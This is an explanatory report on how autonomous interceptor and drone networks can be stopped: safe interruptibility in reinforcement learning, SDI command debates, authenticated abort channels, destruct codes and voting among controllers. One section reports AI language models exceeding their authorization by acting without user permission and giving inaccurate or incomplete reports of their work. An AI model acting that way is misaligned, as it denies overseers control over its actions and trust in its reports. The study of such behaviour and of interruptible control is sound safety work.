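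Intelligence alone does not guarantee that a machine will resist being stopped, though some people argue that any sufficiently intelligent machine would, because being stopped costs it reward. Orseau and Armstrong consider an idealised agent that can learn to behave well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, and prove that designers could make even this agent safely interruptible. Nobody can build it, since it would need unlimited computation. They leave open whether the same is possible for policy search, a family of methods that adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Many of the methods engineers now use to train robots belong to this family.

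### Learning from another unit's interruptions

In a network, a unit can learn from aborts sent to other units. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often brakes, while the passenger in the car behind never intervenes. Both cars learn from the slower journeys that follow, and end up driving in a way that makes the front passenger afraid to brake. This can happen even when the brake works and each car uses a learning method that is safe for a car on its own.

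A simpler case, adapted from one of the paper's proofs, shows how this happens. Two drones succeed only if they approach a target from the same side. Without intervention, drone B goes north 90% of the time, so drone A learns that going north succeeds 90% of the time. If a supervisor then sends B south in half of all trials, A's success rate falls from 90% to 45% in the north and rises from 10% to 55% in the south. A therefore learns to go south, although the supervisor never interrupted it.

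The error arises because A sees only its own action and the result. El Mhamdi and colleagues call such a system an independent learner and prove that Q-learning no longer gives the guarantee for these learners. A joint action learner sees what every unit did, so it would record that north works when both drones go north, which remains true however often the supervisor intervenes. Q-learning keeps the guarantee for joint action learners.

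Recording every combination quickly becomes impossible, since fifty drones with two choices each have about a million billion. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose another solution for independent learners. After each step, every unit receives a signal indicating whether any unit was interrupted, and discards the step if one was. In the example, A would learn only from the uninterrupted trials, and would again learn that north succeeds 90% of the time.

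For a large network this wastes a lot of training. If supervisors independently interrupt each of 50 drones in 5% of steps, at least one interruption occurs in 92% of steps, so the drones can learn from only the remaining 8%. The signal must also reach every unit, which is easy in a simulator but not under jamming. This is another reason to stop learning before the drones go into service.

The proof assumes that every unit observes the full state of the system, which no interceptor can do in a battle, and that each unit stores its estimates in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and warn that a neural network may overfit to the situations that interruptions put it in. They also consider a malicious operator who interrupts one car to teach another a dangerous habit. An intruder who could send false aborts to an interceptor network that was still learning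 might do lasting damage in the same way, even if each abort did little harm.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The most recent evidence about systems exceeding their permission comes from language models. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). The model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and failed to report accurately what it had done (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

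The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on a related test. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran this test itself. The news reports on GPT-6.1 give no comparable figure, so it is unclear how much worse the newer model was.

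Jain also said GPT-6.1 had improved in other ways, including on "model laziness". Training a model to persist with a task may also have made it more likely to exceed its permission, much as awarding a drone points for interceptions could make it less responsive to aborts. Public reporting does not establish that this was the cause.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a summary that describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model follows human intentions, but more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports.

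None of this shows how an interceptor would behave. A language model works through long tasks with many tools, often from loosely worded requests, so it can exceed its permission by misunderstanding what it was asked to do. An interceptor has a few possible actions, its flight may last less than a minute, and a well-designed one has numerical limits on where it may go and what it may attack. Its software would also have a different training history, and separate hardware could stop the warhead from arming regardless of what the software had learned.

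A good result for one version of the Astra models did not carry over to the next, which came from the same company within weeks. This suggests that after each update to its interceptors' learned software, a force would need to retest their response to aborts, even if the update was meant only to improve their aim.

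## Should one controller hold the override, or several?

The safety of an interceptor that obeys every abort depends on the people who can send one. A force could give that power to a single controller who sees the whole battle, or spread it among several who can check one another. American planners argued over a closely related choice in the 1980s, when they tried to design a defence against thousands of Soviet warheads.

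### What a single controller offers

A single controller works from one picture of the battle, so crews should get consistent orders, and two interceptors are less likely to chase the same target. If an airliner is lost, investigators know whose decision to examine.

If only one control post holds the override, an enemy who destroys, jams or takes over that post removes every override at once. A central controller who mistakes a real raid for a radar fault can also disarm every unit with one order, while a regional controller who makes the same mistake disarms only one region.

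### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on ballistic missile defence. An early government study, the Fletcher Report, described an ideal network in which every sensor and weapon would have all the information relevant to its job. Contractors then designed systems close to that ideal, and treated the software that would run the battle as an accessory costing less than 5% of the total.

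A panel of computer scientists and engineers rejected this approach in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The panel compared missile defence to an army, whose commander-in-chief does not direct each soldier. It preferred small battle groups of satellites a few hundred kilometres apart. Satellites within a group would share detailed tracks about every hundredth of a second. They would send a condensed summary upwards, and the wider network might update its picture once a second. That slower rate would be fast enough because missiles move slowly compared with radio signals, so distant events are less urgent.

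Loose coordination wastes some shots. If ten interceptors each picked one of ten missiles at random, they would hit six or seven on average. Satellites that choose from what their own sensors can see should pick the same target less often. The panel's preliminary simulations suggested that they would need about 20% more shots than a perfectly coordinated system to destroy the same number of missiles in the boost phase. The panel thought the extra shots were worthwhile because the software would be simpler and engineers, who could not stage a full-scale test of the whole defence, could test one group and infer how the others would perform.

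The 20% figure applies to choosing targets, not to the authority to stop an attack. The panel still wanted tight coordination for central command authority, and it noted that the requirement for permission to fire could be as strict for a single group as for the entire system. Commanders could also arm only some of the groups. A network can therefore distribute targeting while keeping the veto central.

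David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, resigned from the panel six months before it reported. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he argued that nobody could justifiably trust the software such a defence needed, because engineers could not test it under realistic conditions or know which computers and radio channels would survive an attack, and people would have little chance to intervene. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, he wrote, and programmers had flown to Navy ships by helicopter to make them, but a nuclear war would be over too soon for such repairs.

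Dividing control among several controllers does not fully answer Parnas. He wrote that software becomes harder to build as it gains separately modified parts and connections between them, and several controllers would add both. He had also seen software keep working through partial failures only under certain conditions, including that the failures were statistically independent. The panel's inference from one tested group to the rest also requires independent failures. If every group runs the same program, one bug could make all of them misread the same decoy. To make shared errors less likely, the panel proposed having different manufacturers build the groups.

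In *SDI* (1988), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the dispute and listed four points at which a person might intervene: putting the system on alert, permitting it to fire, switching to back-up software, and choosing tactics for the last phase. Nobody could approve each shot individually, because the defence might have to launch hundreds or thousands of interceptors within minutes. Switching to back-up software is the closest of the four to a modern group abort. The Office doubted its value, since a person would probably notice only a gross malfunction, such as interceptors flying in obviously wrong directions, and might misjudge the cause.

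The Office of Technology Assessment saw difficulties with both central and independent control. If a single computer did all the tracking, the defence would survive only as long as that computer did. Supporters of independent battle managers, the computers that would run each part of the fight, argued that if a piece was reliable, the whole would be too. Critics replied that each piece would have to be very complex to work alone. A typical compromise had three layers, in which local managers fought the battle, regional ones settled competing claims on weapons, and a global one set strategy and dealt with the human commanders. According to the Office, hardly anyone had yet studied in detail how well the alternatives would work.

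The public argument was mostly about whether the software could work. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported the Office's conclusion that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* describes the finding as a "significant probability" of such a failure. It rejects both that finding and the Office's warning that jamming could easily cut the links, though neither side's view was ever tested in battle.

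### Brilliant Pebbles

By 1987 the leading design stored interceptors in large "garage" satellites, so one anti-satellite weapon could destroy many interceptors at once. That year Lowell Wood and Edward Teller of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed Brilliant Pebbles, a constellation of small interceptors that would orbit separately, each with its own sensors and computer. An enemy would have needed a separate weapon to destroy each one. An early version would have had about 7,000 interceptors, with about 700 over the Soviet Union at any time.

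Each pebble could find and attack a missile without central instructions. People on the ground would presumably have kept the decision to arm the constellation, much as the Eastport panel reserved permission to fire for the top level. Arming it would have authorized thousands of separate decisions in advance. To reverse one of them, a controller would have had to find the right pebble among hundreds and contact it during a boost phase of a few minutes, so disarming the whole constellation would have been more practical.

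Brilliant Pebbles still needed a central system, even though the interceptors made decisions on board. The Pentagon later made them part of a smaller plan, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative*, that plan depended on solving problems in battle management and communications, and the software would need development tools that did not yet exist. The government cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993, before anyone had learned how well a ground controller could restrain the interceptors.

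### Forged, blocked and captured orders

An enemy may try to imitate a network's controllers, however many there are. According to Blair's *Loose Cannons* (2020), American nuclear launch orders carry authentication and unlock codes, and go at the same time to the crews who would carry them out and to the other command posts. Blair describes that system as designed to enable the quick use of weapons, not to block it. An abort channel is meant to stop weapons, but it needs similar protection.

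In one common method of authentication, the controller and the interceptor share a secret key. The controller's computer calculates a short code from the order and the key, then sends the code with the order. The interceptor repeats the calculation and ignores the order if the codes differ. If all interceptors hold the same key, an enemy who extracts it from one wreck can forge orders to the rest. To prevent this, designers can give each interceptor its own key, or use digital signatures, which let the interceptor carry a key that can check orders but not create them.

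An enemy without any key can still record a genuine order, such as "all interceptors abort", and replay it on a later day. Each order therefore needs a higher number than the one before, and an interceptor must reject any order whose number is not higher than the last it accepted. A self-destruct order addressed to a single interceptor carries less risk, because that interceptor will already be destroyed when the order is replayed.

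Authentication doesn't help when jamming blocks genuine orders, and the unit then follows its lost-link rule. Authentication also fails if an intruder or a disloyal officer sends orders from inside the control post, because the codes will be genuine. Armed forces guard against a single disloyal person with a two-person rule, under which two authorised people must each act before an order takes effect.

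The two-person rule makes missed aborts more likely. Suppose each person independently misses 5% of needed aborts and wrongly aborts 1% of correct engagements. Requiring both to agree cuts false aborts from 1% to 0.01% but raises missed aborts from 5% to 9.75%. A force could therefore reserve the rule for group orders and let one person stop a single shot.

The Eastport Study Group expected satellites to be harder to secure than crewed posts because nobody is aboard to notice something odd. It said "external override and reload capabilities" needed special attention and concluded that existing security systems were unsuitable. An intruder who can reload an interceptor with new software can change what it treats as a target or a valid order, so the reload channel needs stronger protection than the abort channel.

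### Why an order to stop is safer than a new target

Suppose an intruder takes over the channel to 50 interceptors in flight. If the channel carries only aborts, at worst 50 attackers get through. If it also carries new targets, the interceptors may hit friendly aircraft as well. The difference is greatest in peacetime, when a forged abort sends a patrolling drone home but a forged target could send it into an airliner.

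A stop-only channel limits the kinds of harm an intruder can do, but not always the amount. During a nuclear attack, a forged abort could let a warhead destroy a city. Some aborts also resemble retargeting, because if a controller can divert a missile to any point on a map, an intruder can send it to a crowded one. Designers could load a few safe disposal areas before launch, so that an abort order can only select among them.

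### Destroying nuclear missiles after a mistaken launch

The most detailed public design for an abort channel is for nuclear missiles, not interceptors. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, by the physicist Sherman Frankel (1990), proposed fitting missiles with a device that would destroy them in flight after an accidental or unauthorised launch. The United States and the Soviet Union had promised in 1971 to make every effort to render a missile launched this way harmless, but Frankel pointed out that the United States had built nothing that could do so.

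In his design, satellites or radars detect the launch and a control centre checks whether anyone authorised it. If no one did, satellites relay a destruct code to the warheads. The code is a random 32-bit number, one of about four billion possibilities, and the missile holds a copy. If the missile accepts no more than 100 tries, an enemy has about one chance in 43 million of guessing right. Because the codes are random, stealing one would not help an enemy guess the next.

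Frankel calculated that a 12-watt transmitter in geosynchronous orbit could send 50 codes, six times each, within ten minutes. By his formula, sending them within a 40-second interceptor flight would take about 180 watts. The formula accounts for receiver noise but not for jamming, which an interceptor is much more likely to meet.

He also divided the authority. Different people would handle launching and destroying, except at the level where a launch can be decided. If the president delegated the power to launch, he would have to delegate the power to destroy to the same level. Several centres could each hold part of a code, so that a spy in one centre could not use the code. The missile could accept any two of three parts, for example, so that losing one centre would not block the order.

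The main objection was that an enemy might steal the codes and disarm the country. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser on an earlier decision. Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, refused to put destruct mechanisms on operational missiles because it feared the Soviets would find a way to set them all off. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk".

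To make stolen destruct codes useless, Frankel proposed a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct device. Leaders could send it once they had irrevocably decided on war, even before the launch order. This suits a deliberate nuclear strike better than air defence, because a commander who switched off aborts at the start of a real raid could not save an airliner that strayed into it ten minutes later.

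Retired submarine commanders also objected, telling Frankel that the device would make their missiles more complex and less reliable. Another objection was that a president who could cancel a launch for 20 minutes afterward might be more willing to launch on an uncertain warning. Frankel acknowledged this argument but thought the history of the previous 40 years made it unrealistic.

The country under the missile's path would also need proof that the warhead was no longer a threat. Disarming it by radio would be cheapest, but the country's radar would still show it coming, and a conventional explosion might be faked. Frankel therefore considered setting off the warhead in space at very low yield, so that satellites could detect the X-rays. Aborting an interceptor rarely requires convincing a foreign government within minutes, although aborting one fired from orbit might.

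### Three controllers and one vote

Frankel's split codes amount to a vote. To use invented error rates, suppose three controllers watch the same engagement independently, and each misses a needed abort 5% of the time and issues a false one 1% of the time.

| Who can abort | Missed aborts | False aborts | What an intruder with one vote can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller alone | 5% | 1% | Force or block any abort |
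| Any one of three | 0.0125% | 2.97% | Force any abort |
| Two of three together | 0.73% | 0.03% | Neither, if the other two agree |
| All three together | 14.3% | 0.0001% | Block any abort |

If any one of three controllers can abort, and each independently misses a needed abort with probability 0.05, all three miss it with probability 0.05³. False aborts are more likely than with one controller, because any of the three can cause one. Requiring all three to agree makes false aborts rarer but missed aborts more likely. Requiring two of the three to agree makes both errors rarer than with one controller.

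The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 engagements are mistakes, and a wrong interception does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good. The expected harm from both kinds of error equals about 135 lost interceptions with one controller, 29 if any of three can abort, 18 if two of the three must agree to abort, and 357 if all three must. If the harm were more than about 78 times the good, letting any one of the three abort would be best. Requiring all three to agree is best against a possible nuclear warhead, where losing the interception is far worse.

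Voting also takes time. Suppose the three controllers need 14, 20 and 32 seconds to recognise a mistake and decide, and sending and carrying out the order takes 2 more. On a 40-second flight, evidence of the mistake must arrive within 24 seconds of launch to allow an abort if any one controller can order it. The limit is 18 seconds if two must agree and 6 if all three must.

Jamming changes the result again if the interceptor counts the votes itself. If each message has an independent 50% chance of being lost, requiring two votes causes 54% of needed aborts to be missed, compared with 14% when one vote is enough. The controllers could instead combine their votes on the ground and send one order over three separate links, which would cut missed aborts to about 13%. The computer that combines the votes then becomes a target. With a split signing key, it could not forge an order by itself, because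 a valid signature would need parts from two controllers.

### When the controllers make the same mistake

All these percentages assume that errors are independent, the condition Parnas doubted a missile defence could meet. Three people looking at the same faulty radar picture will tend to make the same mistake.

Suppose each controller still misses 5% of needed aborts, but in 2% of cases a shared fault causes all three to miss together. If two of the three must agree to abort, missed aborts rise from 0.73% to 2.3%. If any one can abort alone, they rise from 0.0125% to 2.0%, or 160 times as many. Adding a fourth or fifth controller would barely help, because the shared 2% would remain.

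A force gains more from giving its controllers different information than from adding controllers. Three officers aboard USS Gettysburg might all have voted to fire, since people on the ship believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. A second vote from the carrier's approach controllers would have been much more useful, because they had already spoken to the first jet's crew. Separate radars and software from different makers help for the same reason.

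### When a controller sends false messages

An interceptor that counts votes can tolerate one captured controller out of three, as long as the two honest ones agree. Reaching agreement among the controllers, for example on which of them will stop which interceptors, is harder because a captured controller can send each of the others a different message.

Suppose controller A tells B to abort a group of interceptors and tells C to let it continue. When B and C compare messages, C knows that either A lied or B is misreporting what A said, but cannot tell which. Adding a fourth controller, D, resolves this. If A tells B and C to abort and tells D to continue, and all three pass on what they heard, each has two reports of "abort" and one of "continue", so they all follow the majority and abort. If A is honest and D is the liar, B and C still each have two true reports and one false one.

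Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to agree when f of them may send false messages. In a group of n, a member cannot wait for more than n − f replies, because f members may stay silent. But the silent members may be honest controllers whose links are jammed, so f of the replies that arrive may be false. The honest replies, at least n − 2f, outnumber the false ones only if n is greater than 3f. A group therefore needs four controllers to tolerate one that sends false messages, and seven to tolerate two. The three centres planned for Golden Dome would be one too few to tolerate a single false controller.

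Digital signatures let B show C the order that A signed, so a smaller group is enough if messages always arrive within a known time. Jamming removes that guarantee, and the minimum group size returns to 3f + 1. Control posts joined by buried cables could probably exchange the extra messages in well under a second, but satellites would have to exchange them by radio during the attack.

### Comparing three designs

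The table compares a single controller with two alternatives. In the layered design, a regional controller can stop interceptors in one region and a central controller can stop any of them. In the distributed design, three equal controllers share the override and two must agree to use it. The ratings are judgments based on the arguments and examples above, since no force has published a trial comparing the three.

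| | Single | Layered | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast for one track, slow for many | Fast, because regions share the work | Slower, because each abort needs a second vote |
| Resistance to jamming | Poor if there is one post and one link | Good, because a region cut off from the centre can still act | Good if the controllers use separate links |
| Missed aborts | Depend on one person noticing | Rare, because either level can act | Rare, unless the controllers share a faulty picture |
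| False aborts | One mistake can stop every unit | More frequent, but most affect one region | Rarest |
| Accountability | Clear | Clear if the rules settle which order prevails | Blurred, because no one person decides |

For most networks, the layered design looks like the best starting point. A regional controller has fewer tracks to watch and may have time to stop a single shot, and the centre can catch what the region misses. However, both levels can issue false aborts. A false abort matters little if it stops one interceptor and another is ready behind it, but it matters a great deal if it stops hundreds. An order to stop that many, or to retarget any interceptor, should need a second vote from someone with a different view of the battle.

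If the two levels disagree about an interceptor in flight, the order to stop should normally prevail. A mistaken order to continue may lead the interceptor to hit an airliner before anyone corrects it, while a mistaken abort may leave time for another shot. Commanders might reverse that priority for ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, and crews would need to know before the battle which rule applied.

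Voting makes it harder to say who is responsible for a death. If two of three controllers vote to let an engagement continue and the target proves to be an airliner, each can blame the other. One solution, based on the Army's principle that a commander cannot delegate responsibility, is to have one named commander choose the voting rule and answer for its results. The network could also record each vote and what that controller's screen showed at the time.
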